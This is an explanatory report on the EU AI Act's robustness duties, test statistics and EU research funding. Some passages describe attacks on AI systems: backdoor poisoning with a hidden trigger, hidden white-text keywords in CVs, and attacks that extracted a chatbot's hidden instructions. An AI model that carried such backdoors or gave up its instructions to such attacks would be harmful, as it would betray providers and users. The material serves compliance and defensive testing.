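# Public research funding for AI robustness and reliability, and the legal requirements on high-risk AI

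## High-risk AI rules and the public funding of AI research

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, leaves most software alone, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, broadly those that could injure people or unfairly deprive them of a job, a loan or a school place. Anyone who sells such a system in the EU will have to show beforehand that it is accurate, secure and robust, meaning that it still performs well when inputs or conditions change. Researchers do not yet fully know how to show this, and governments fund work on the question.

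Legislators write the duties, while research ministries and funding agencies choose the projects. The Act does not exempt a company from its duties because the research has not yet produced results. A government could fund a great deal of good work on robust AI without helping anyone comply.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the Act's classification rules, gives two routes into the high-risk category.

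The product route covers AI in goods regulated by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must also be assessed by an outside body before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

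Under the use route, a system's classification depends on what people use it for. Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is high-risk by this route, even though it isn't part of a regulated product and cannot physically hurt anyone. Systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. A provider who relies on this exception must write down the reasons and register the system. The exception never applies to software that profiles individuals.

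The product route is harder to apply because its second condition depends on other laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the procedures that each of these laws prescribes and found that gaps in them carry over to the high-risk rules. For example, EU law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even in classes where other devices need it. Custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient may therefore fall entirely outside the high-risk rules.

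The boundary of the high-risk category also moved in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside vehicles and aircraft. Few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B; sector-specific laws are to incorporate its requirements instead.

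### What the provider must show before sale

The provider must show that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight and, in Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

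In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split these articles into 87 single obligations, which four raters with a background in AI then sorted. Only a minority dealt directly with risks peculiar to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most required the provider to run a process or produce a document. The number of obligations is a poor guide to effort, since one line on robustness may take a company more work than twenty lines on record-keeping. But there is a limit to what robustness research can contribute, because much of the work of compliance is organisational and can't be done in a laboratory.

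Conformity assessment is how a provider shows, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For some systems the provider does this alone, which the Act calls internal control, while others need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system (its standing procedures for design, testing and monitoring).

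| Kind of system | Example | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | Recognising faces at a distance | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and opts for internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, the other seven areas | CV-sorting software | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
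| Annex I, Section A | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B | AI safety components in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, once that law includes the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 for machinery; no common date for the rest |

For most Annex III uses, then, no one outside the provider has to see the evidence before the system goes on sale. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market, may ask for it later. The European Commission's *Article 43* also requires the provider to repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. Changes to a self-learning system do not require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them from the start.

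Until this summer, there was disagreement over what an assessor must examine in products. Jacobs and colleagues objected that, under the Act's original wording, some products could pass without anyone checking the provider's quality management. That is a serious omission for a system whose behaviour may drift in use, because a single inspection cannot catch the drift. The Commission's first draft of the European Union's Omnibus fixed this, but it would have let some products pass on an audit of the organisation, with no test of the system. The adopted text calls for both checks.

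### The presumption that a harmonised standard creates

None of the 87 obligations comes with a test protocol or a pass mark. Technical standards are supposed to supply these. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested from the European standards bodies and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Providers don't have to follow one, but if they do, their system "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers those requirements, so a standard on accuracy would give no presumption about robustness.

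In practice, this shifts the burden of proof, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An authority that doubts the system's conformity has to disprove it. A provider that chooses its own methods instead must argue that its tests were the right ones and that its results were good enough.

Standards also affect who assesses a system. The provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied the standards in full, or has applied common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Some product laws contain a similar option, which lets a manufacturer who follows the sector's harmonised standards do without a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that, read literally, the Act would not treat such a product as high-risk, because it does not have to undergo outside assessment. They argued against the literal reading, and the Omnibus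 supports their position. The manufacturer keeps the option, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, manufacturers cannot use the option for a product that contains high-risk AI.

As of October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the requested standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The standards on accuracy and robustness were still in development. These are the most direct link between the law and the research budget, because a standards committee can only specify a test that someone has already shown to work.

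### When the duties begin

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Omnibus delayed these dates by sixteen and twelve months, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reason given in its preamble is that standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament took its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, the Council of member states decided on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the act on 8 July. EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law, confirms the signature date and gives 24 July as the publication date. The act entered into force on 27 July, the third day after publication and six days before the old Annex III deadline. Parliament's timeline conflicts with these records, giving 29 May as the date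 both bodies adopted the act.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the high-risk duties begin may keep selling identical units without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for use by public authorities face a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A company that finishes its CV-sorting software in November 2027 therefore has far less need of a robustness test than one that finishes in January 2028, which makes it harder to estimate demand for such tests when the duties begin.

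### Four ways for a government to pay

The most familiar form of public research funding is the competitive grant. An agency publishes a call with a topic and a budget, teams from universities and companies submit proposals, reviewers score them, and the winners receive funding for a few years' work. The public gets papers, code and prototypes in return. The agency has to fix the topic well before the first results, which is a weakness in a field that changes as fast as AI.

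A government can also fund shared facilities, such as a mock hospital ward or a closed stretch of road, where developers test their own products. The funding covers equipment and staff. Each test produces knowledge about one particular product, which the developer may not want to publish.

In a pilot, a hospital or an employment office tries the system in its daily work and receives a grant that covers at least part of the cost of the disruption. Pilots reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, such as a new scanner that degrades the images or nurses who learn to ignore the alarm. They take a long time to arrange, and results from one hospital may not apply to another.

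A government can also employ the researchers itself, as the United States does at its National Institute of Standards and Technology and Britain does at its AI Security Institute. A standing institute can change its research priorities without a new call for proposals. It can also maintain resources, such as measurement methods and reference data, that university researchers have little incentive to keep up once a grant ends.

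Funding for standards work is hard to place among these four. The European Commission gives the standards bodies grants for drafting, and StandICT.eu, a fellowship scheme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts who sit on international committees. That is roughly €8,000 each, and it covers information technology in general, not only AI.

Funders commonly use technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that began at NASA, to state how mature they expect a piece of work to be. In the version that EU research programmes use, level 1 means that researchers have observed a basic principle, level 3 that an experiment has proved the concept, and level 4 that the technology works in a laboratory. At levels 5 and 6, it works in an environment that resembles the intended one. At level 7, a prototype works in the real setting. The system is complete and qualified at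 level 8, and at level 9 it has been shown to work in actual use. Research grants tend to fall in the lower half of the scale, and facilities and pilots in the upper half. A provider's system is at about level 8 just before its conformity assessment.

The readiness scale suits AI less well than it suits spacecraft parts. Robustness always concerns how a particular kind of performance holds up under a particular change, so a diagnostic system at level 9 in the hospital that trained it may be no better than level 5 in a hospital with different scanners and patients. Test methods also have readiness levels. A finished product can reach the market while the only way to measure its robustness is still a level-3 idea in a doctoral thesis.

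### What it means for funding to match the rules

How well research funding matches the rules depends on its amount, subject, maturity and timing. *Amount* is whether the money is enough for the work the legal duties make necessary, regardless of how it compares with last year's budget. *Subject* is whether projects study the kinds of system, and the kinds of change in conditions, that providers will be responsible for. *Maturity* is whether results arrive in a form that providers and notified bodies can use, such as a documented test procedure rather than a promising paper. *Timing* is whether results arrive early enough for a standards committee or a company to adopt them before the duties apply. Timing is the only one of the four that legislators can improve without spending money, by postponing the date on which the duties apply.

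Research that poorly matches the legal requirements can still be worth funding. Level-2 work on why neural networks fail may be the best use of public money, even if it does nothing to help a company meet a 2027 deadline.

A hypothetical case shows how public funding can be large enough but still have the wrong topic, output and timing for a company that the law affects. A government announces €300 million for "robust AI" from 2026 to 2031, which we assume is ample. Most of the winning teams study how to stop people from fooling image recognition systems with deliberately altered pictures. The company has forty employees and sells CV-sorting software. It needs to know whether its ranking of applicants holds up when they use a new CV template or come from a country with different school certificates. The funded projects are due to end at technology readiness level 4, with code that works on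 public image collections, but the company needs a written procedure with a pass mark that it can include in its technical documentation. The first final reports come out in 2030, more than two years after the company's legal duties begin. A €3 million project to produce a test of ranking software by mid-2027 would probably help the company, whereas doubling the original budget would not.

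## What robustness and reliability mean in law and in testing

Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, contains neither a test nor a pass mark, so the company with the CV-sorting software has to look elsewhere for both. The article has five paragraphs and fewer than 500 words.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It does not set a numerical level. According to *Recital 74*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The preamble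 guides interpretation of the Act but is not legally binding.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, rather than providers, to encourage the development of measurement methods and benchmarks where appropriate. Benchmarks are shared tasks and data sets for comparing systems. The Commission must work with metrology authorities, the public bodies responsible for units and measuring instruments. The European Commission's *Recital 74* compares this work with EU law on legal metrology, which aims at accurate measurement and fair trade. That law relies on agreed physical units, but robustness has no agreed unit. Paragraph 2 sets no deadline or budget.

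Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 requires providers to disclose foreseeable circumstances in which the system may create risks, so a known weakness with noisy images may still have to appear in the instructions.

Paragraph 4 covers unintended failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also eliminate or minimise the risk of what the Act calls feedback loops, where biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, recruitment software that learns from an employer's decisions might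 rank graduates of one school too low. The employer then hires few of them, and the software learns from those decisions to rank later graduates of the school even lower.

Paragraph 5 covers deliberate interference by outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it lists attacks in terms that are unusually concrete for this law. In data poisoning, an attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the provider builds on. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make the model err, and confidentiality attacks extract private information, such as training records. The list ends with "model flaws", which the article does not explain. Providers need measures against the listed attacks and flaws only "where appropriate".

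The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the wording of Article 15 but changed its scope. High-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, now count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. It may limit individual duties in Articles 9 to 15 to the extent that they are already covered in this way. A manufacturer of these products may therefore not learn how much of Article 15 it has to meet until a year before its duties begin.

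### Accuracy, robustness, reliability and cybersecurity

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, and a system can have either accuracy or robustness without the other. For example, software that rejects every job applicant is useless for hiring, but it is completely robust to changes in a CV because its output never changes.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time under stated conditions. If a diagnostic system fails on average once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of completing 1,000 uses without a failure. A clinic that does 50 scans a day reaches 1,000 uses in 20 days. The word "reliability" does not appear in Article 15. The nearest equivalent is the requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

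Robustness and cybersecurity are harder to separate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes them by cause. Robustness, in paragraph 4, concerns unintended disruptions, while cybersecurity, in paragraph 5, concerns attacks. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. They call it natural robustness when the data changes without deliberate interference, for example through noise or a different patient population, and adversarial robustness when someone has altered the input to cause an error. Much of their published robustness research therefore bears on the Act's cybersecurity duty. A funder that pays for ten projects on adversarial images may mistakenly believe it has covered the robustness duty, because those projects cover part of the cybersecurity duty instead.

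Some cases are hard to classify. A job applicant who hides keywords in white text on a CV intends to change the ranking, but is also an ordinary applicant using the form as offered. Lawyers could argue over whether this is an attack by an unauthorised third party or a foreseeable result of letting people write their own CVs, but the provider has to test for it in either case.

### Open questions in the wording

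Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues identified this mismatch as a legal problem. Suppose a provider could raise accuracy on noisy images from 88% to 90% by doubling the computing cost. If 88% suits the purpose, paragraph 1 might not require the improvement, but paragraph 4 might, since a more resilient system is clearly possible.

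Nolte and colleagues pointed out that the Act also leaves "consistent" performance and "lifecycle" undefined. A diagnostic system could have the same average accuracy every month while it improves for men and worsens for women, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as consistent performance. A lifecycle might end when the provider stops updating the software or when the last hospital switches it off, and those dates can be ten years apart.

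Another difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, whereas most technical research tests models. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system also includes the sensors, the surrounding software, the screen and often a person who approves the result. A fragile model can be part of a robust system if monitoring software detects bad inputs and passes those cases to a person. A system can also fail despite having a robust model, for instance when the software that shrinks images removes details the model needs.

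Nolte and colleagues also found the rule on feedback loops and the phrase "model flaws" problematic. The feedback rule applies to systems that continue to learn after sale. It does not plainly cover a provider that sells a fixed model and trains next year's version on this year's decisions, though this might create the same loop more slowly. "Model flaws" is broad enough to include every mistake a statistical model makes.

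### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a system robust means little until one specifies which performance must stay stable (the "robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand (the "robustness to what"). (The paper cites the resilience duty as Article 15(3), but it is Article 15(4) in the official text.) A technical report that the European standards bodies have adopted defines robustness as keeping up performance under any circumstances, which no system does, so every product would fail if the definition were read literally.

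The "of what" is a choice of metric. Precision is the share of the items a system selects that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that it selects. A filter that picks videos for children needs high precision, because showing a harmful video does more damage than hiding some harmless ones. A shop that uses cameras to detect thieves may prefer high recall and accept false alarms. If a dirty lens halves precision but leaves recall unchanged, the shop could reasonably call its system robust because it still detects the same share of thieves, but the customers it wrongly stops would have good reason to disagree.

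What a system must be robust to depends on the use case, the data and the model, which Tamponi and colleagues call drivers. The use case covers the field, the task and the surroundings. Software that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. Self-driving cars need protection from adversarial attacks, while a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

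Images and text need different tests because noise, blur and bad weather affect images, while typing errors, substituted words and shifts in style affect text. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it in order to make it more robust, works badly on poor-quality data. The model may then look more robust than it is if the tester tries only weak attacks.

Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals inside a neural network, tends to raise accuracy but makes some networks more vulnerable to attack. A provider who tunes only for accuracy may therefore reduce robustness without noticing.

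Tamponi and colleagues compared two medical studies that show how much robustness tests can differ. Both studies concerned neural networks that detect disease in images and used the same metric, which measures how well a system's scores separate sick from healthy cases. One group, studying kidney cancer, trained its network on tissue slides from a large American archive, tested it on slides from Aachen, and subjected it to six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other group trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. It ran no attacks because it wanted to know whether performance would hold up in a different population.

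Neither test can replace the other. A tuberculosis detector might withstand all six attacks and still fail in an American hospital. The test across countries is also hard to interpret, because the Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American images showed only features associated with it. Part of any drop in performance could therefore come from the labels rather than the patients. Tamponi and colleagues concluded that general standards need a further layer for each field of use.

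### From the legal text to an audit

Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 87 obligations from the high-risk rules, eight of them from Article 15. Their raters judged that six of the eight deal directly with risks specific to AI, one prescribes a process, and one requires a document. All 18 obligations in Article 9, on risk management, prescribe processes. Article 15 is therefore one of the few parts of the rules, along with those on data and human oversight, where technical research can help directly. The count is approximate because the raters agreed less on which obligations deal directly with AI risks than on the other two categories, and all four raters worked at the same institution.

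Schnitzer and colleagues also derived a list of 40 sources of risk from the legal text. Ten come from Article 15, five of them from the single sentence that lists attacks. Robustness in general has one entry, "lack of robustness". Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use, is not on the list, although other catalogues of AI risks usually include it. The Act is therefore more specific about attacks than about changes such as new scanners and new CV templates, which nearly every provider will encounter.

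Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, matched the duties in Article 15 with seven methods of verification. They classed five as tests:

- stress testing, which exposes the system to extreme loads and unusual cases;
- drift detection, which looks for changes in the incoming data;
- chaos engineering, which injects faults on purpose;
- red teaming, in which experts attack the system;
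- calibration, which checks whether a system that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time.

The other two methods check that the system has a backup component and a way to hand control to a person. Some of the five tests are closer to this kind of check than their label suggests. For red teaming, the assessor examines whether the provider has carried out adversarial testing, and could record that it has without learning how the system performed. None of the seven methods has a pass mark, and there is no separate entry for poisoned training data or feedback loops.

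In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), an audit starts from a specific robustness claim, which names the model or system, the behaviour that must continue, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion (the result that counts as good enough). For example, a provider might claim that an image classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when the pictures contain noise of a stated strength. The auditor then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Besides test results, the evidence may include logs, data and design documents, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see.

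Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies selected from 2,890 records. For example, the test data should cover rare cases and all relevant groups of people, and auditors should repeat the assessment when the data, the users or the model change. In the summer of 2026, 128 practitioners rated the list, and about 81% of their ratings were favourable. Comments from two practitioners led to a 44th requirement, that auditors should identify the outside models, data and services on which a system depends and state how limited access to these restricts the conclusion. The researchers have not yet tried the list in a real audit, so it is unknown whether audits that follow it catch more failures.

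### Measures of robustness and the limits of certificates

For natural changes, the simplest measure is the loss of performance under a shift:

loss = A(ordinary data) − A(changed data)

Here A is accuracy or whatever other metric suits the purpose. The result is an average over the changed data, which is adequate as long as nobody is choosing the changes. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, so adversarial robustness calls for worst-case accuracy:

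A(ε) = the share of test inputs x for which f(x + d) is correct for every change d of size at most ε

In this formula, f is the model and ε (epsilon) is the limit on the size of a change to the input, such as how much each pixel's brightness may change. Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is one of the permitted options.

A tester cannot try every possible change to a picture within the limit, so attack software searches for one that makes the model wrong. If it succeeds on 40 out of 100 pictures, worst-case accuracy on those 100 pictures is at most 60%. Formal certification proves mathematically that no change within the limit can alter the model's output for a given picture. If the proof succeeds for 45 of the pictures that the model classifies correctly, worst-case accuracy is at least 45%. The true figure is between 45% and 60%, and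 narrowing that range would require a stronger attack or a stronger proof.

Within its limits, a certificate is better evidence than any number of failed attacks, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But Tamponi and colleagues noted that such proofs rely on restrictive assumptions. A small ε does not cover a picture rotated by ten degrees, since rotation changes many pixels by a large amount even though a person sees the same object. The certificate no longer applies once the provider retrains the model. It also does not show that the output is correct, since a model can be provably stable while wrongly classifying a tumour as harmless.

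The proof also covers only the pictures that the tester ran it on. The tester can only estimate statistically how often it would succeed on pictures from next year's patients. Owotogbe and colleagues add that verification can take a lot of computing, and that some methods establish the result only with a stated probability.

### A fall from 95% to 88%

If a classifier labels 95% of clear pictures correctly but only 88% of noisy ones, its accuracy is 7 percentage points lower on the noisy pictures. Its error rate is 12% instead of 5%, or 2.4 times as high. A provider would probably quote the drop in accuracy, and a critic the increase in the error rate. Article 15 sets no threshold for either.

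The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This helps a little, because a provider may not see the 88% result and then set the target at 85%, but the provider still chooses the target before testing.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, proposed a rule for setting it, as part of a set of compliance checks that run automatically whenever a company updates its software:

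required level = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation. Suppose the provider claims 95% and the floor is 85%. If the tolerated drop is 5 points, the classifier needs 90% on noisy pictures and fails. If the tolerated drop is 10 points, the same classifier needs 85% and passes.

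Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the rule still requires a subjective choice, but they want it recorded so that an assessor can contest it. That is better than leaving the number in a script, where it is hard to find. However, the rule favors providers that claim lower performance. If the provider had initially claimed 90%, the classifier would have passed with a tolerated drop of 5 points. Only the floor limits how much a provider can gain by claiming less.

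A sensible threshold would also have to account for how often the noise occurs. If 1% of a hospital's pictures are noisy, overall accuracy drops only from 95% to 94.9%. If half are, it drops to 91.5%. The threshold should also depend on whether the 70 extra mistakes per 1,000 noisy pictures are missed tumours or false alarms, but accuracy does not measure the difference. The 88% is also an estimate. If it comes from 1,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 90%, so the test would not settle whether the system meets a target of 87%.

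### Three thousand trials without a failure

Many safety claims concern failures much rarer than 12 in 100. Suppose a provider wants to show that its system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, the tester needs so many trials that a system with a rate of exactly 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure:

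0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 trials. A test plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,700.

A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The provider therefore needs either a system far better than the target or many more trials.

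The 3,000 trials also cover only one set of conditions. Suppose the system has to work on five types of scanner and in four groups of patients, which makes 20 combinations. A good average could hide a bad result in one of them. If the provider must show the failure rate for each combination, it needs about 60,000 trials to have 95% confidence in each result separately. To be 95% confident that all 20 results hold at once, it needs about 6,000 trials per combination, or 120,000 in total.

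The trials are assumed to be independent, and this is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Thirty images from each of 100 patients are not 3,000 independent trials, because a system may fail on all thirty images of a patient with unusual anatomy, or on none. Each trial also needs a correct answer for comparison, so 60,000 medical trials, each on a different patient, require 60,000 confirmed diagnoses.

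The calculation does not work well for attacks. If 200 attacks drawn at random from a collection all fail, the same formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the attacks in that collection would succeed. But a real attacker will look for an attack outside the collection, where this result does not apply.

### What current methods can test

The table applies these methods to the duties in Article 15. A "yes" means a competent tester can produce a result that another tester could repeat.

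| Duty | Can current methods test it? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy (paragraph 3) | Yes | Accuracy in populations outside the sample |
| Resilience to a specified fault or natural change (paragraph 4) | Yes | Changes that nobody thought to specify |
| Backups and fail-safe plans (paragraph 4) | Yes, by switching components off | Rare combinations of faults |
| Consistency throughout the lifecycle (paragraph 1) | In part, by monitoring for drift | Future conditions |
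| Being "as resilient as possible" (paragraph 4) | In part, by comparison with other designs | Whether a better design exists |
| Feedback loops (paragraph 4) | In part, by simulation and monitoring | How people will react to the outputs |
| Adversarial examples (paragraph 5) | In part, with attacks and certificates | Large or unusual changes; new attacks |
| Poisoning and confidentiality attacks (paragraph 5) | In part, with known attacks and checks of the data | Hidden triggers; new attacks |
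| An "appropriate" level (paragraph 1) | No | The level itself, which is a matter of judgement |
| Resistance to "model flaws" (paragraph 5) | No | What the term means |

Poisoning is difficult to rule out because a poisoned model can behave normally on every input that lacks the attacker's trigger. For example, it might classify road signs correctly unless a small yellow square appears in one corner. Ordinary accuracy tests will not find this flaw, no matter how many pictures they include.

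General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Several duties then fall on those companies. Nolte and colleagues pointed out that the Act contains no robustness duty for the models themselves. If the CV-sorting company builds on another firm's language model and sells the result under its own name, it bears the full duty under Article 15, and the firm that trained the model has no corresponding duty.

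Paul and Nandy explain that accuracy is harder to determine for such systems because they have no fixed set of possible answers and can give different answers to the same question. A tester who asks one question 3,000 times learns how much the answers to that question vary, but nothing about other questions. The company can keep a fixed set of questions and ask them again after every change.

Paul and Nandy did this with an advisory chatbot that used a language model to answer 12,000 queries a day from a store of documents. After three rebuilds of the document store in six weeks, the share of false answers on 500 fixed questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model had not changed. They also ran 200 attacks, of which 23% extracted the system's hidden instructions and 8% produced advice that the chatbot was supposed to withhold. A small company could obtain useful results like these,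 but they come from one chatbot, and the nine checks for Article 15 centre on such attacks rather than on natural changes.

The company cannot do much about faults inside the model it buys. The supplier has to publish a summary of the training content, but this will not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents. The supplier may also update the model, and earlier test results would then apply only to the old version. The amended Article 25 addresses part of this by requiring the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the company needs to comply. The agreement could include notice of updates and the right to keep using an old version. A search for hidden triggers would probably require access to the model's internal workings, and a company with forty employees is in a weak position to negotiate for that.

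## EU research grants for robust AI

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, is the main source of EU money for AI projects. A company can apply for a grant to develop a robustness test only if the European Commission has published a funding topic that covers such a test.

### From a legal duty to a research result

The Commission announces topics in work programmes, which usually cover two years. Each topic has a budget, a list of expected outcomes and often a readiness level that projects should reach. The AI, Data and Robotics Association, whose members include companies, universities and research institutes, helps the Commission design some of the calls on AI. The EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, reported in *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) that calls designed with such partnerships accounted for only 15% of Horizon Europe's AI grants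 at the end of 2022.

SecureAI, a call for research on attacks against AI systems, illustrates the timetable. It is part of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025), and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) runs it. Martínez and Ripa (2026), in *Opportunities in the call-2026 of Cluster-3 "Civil Security" Horizon Europe*, told Spanish applicants when to expect projects to start. In its notice *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, the Dutch enterprise agency RVO estimates that each project will take three years.

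| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission adopts the work programme | 11 December 2025 | |
| The call opens | 3 March 2026 | 3 months |
| Deadline for proposals | 15 September 2026 | 6 months |
| Projects start | May to September 2027 | 8 to 12 months |
| Projects end | May to September 2030 | 3 years |

The process takes about four and a half years from the adopted text to the final results. Most of that time is research, so deciding on the proposals instantly would save at most a year. The SecureAI projects will be at most seven months old when the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027. They will end about two years after the duties begin for medical devices and the other products in Section A of Annex I. Teams usually publish papers and code during a project, so some results will be available sooner.

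An earlier call, on the security of AI systems, has better timing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, published the call by December 2022 and closed it in November 2023. Funding agencies then have five months to tell applicants the outcome and three more to sign the grants, according to *Explainable and Robust AI*, a record kept by Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU digital funding. On that schedule, three-year projects would end by July 2027, six years after the legal proposal. That would be about four months before the Annex III duties apply, which is still very little time for a standards committee to adopt a new test. Under the Act's original dates, the projects would have ended almost a year after those duties began.

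### The calls closest to Article 15

The 2023 call "Security of robust AI systems" focused on attacks. According to the text reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Security of robust AI systems* (2022), the Commission expected projects to deliver security by design, resilience to adversarial attacks, and machine learning that takes more account of context. It named data poisoning as a particular concern and hoped the work would lead to "possible certification schemes in the future". Applicants had to show awareness of the proposed AI Act, which they could do in one paragraph of the proposal. The call drew 54 proposals, which competed for €12 million. EuroAccess' *Security of robust AI systems* gives a grant size of €4 million to €6 million, so there was enough money for two or three projects.

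The 2024 call "Explainable and Robust AI" best fits the duty on unintended failures in Article 15(4). The Commission wanted systems that work reliably in real-world conditions and detect when those conditions no longer hold. A hospital could use such a system to notice when a new scanner produces images unlike those in the training data. But each project needed to contribute to only one of two outcomes, robustness or explainability. A team could therefore win a grant without improving robustness, by working only on explainability, which relates more to the transparency duties in Article 13.

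This call, the one most relevant to natural robustness, replaced an earlier version with a budget of €30 million. The earlier version, recorded on Ideal-ist's earlier *Explainable and Robust AI* page, was due to open on 15 November 2023, but the Commission cancelled it that day. The Commission had explained in October that new topics could better meet the policy needs arising from generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The replacement covered generative models, but its budget was only €15 million and its deadline was six months later. The change shows that the Commission can correct a topic when the technology changes, at least before applications open.

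According to Ideal-ist's record, 131 proposals competed for the remaining €15 million. The 92 that passed the quality threshold requested €673 million in total. The Commission selected three for funding, all of which scored 15 out of 15. Another eleven scored at least 14, and funding them at the average request of €7.3 million would have cost about €80 million. However, the scores measure the quality of the proposals, and an excellent proposal on explainability would have done little to help systems meet Article 15(4).

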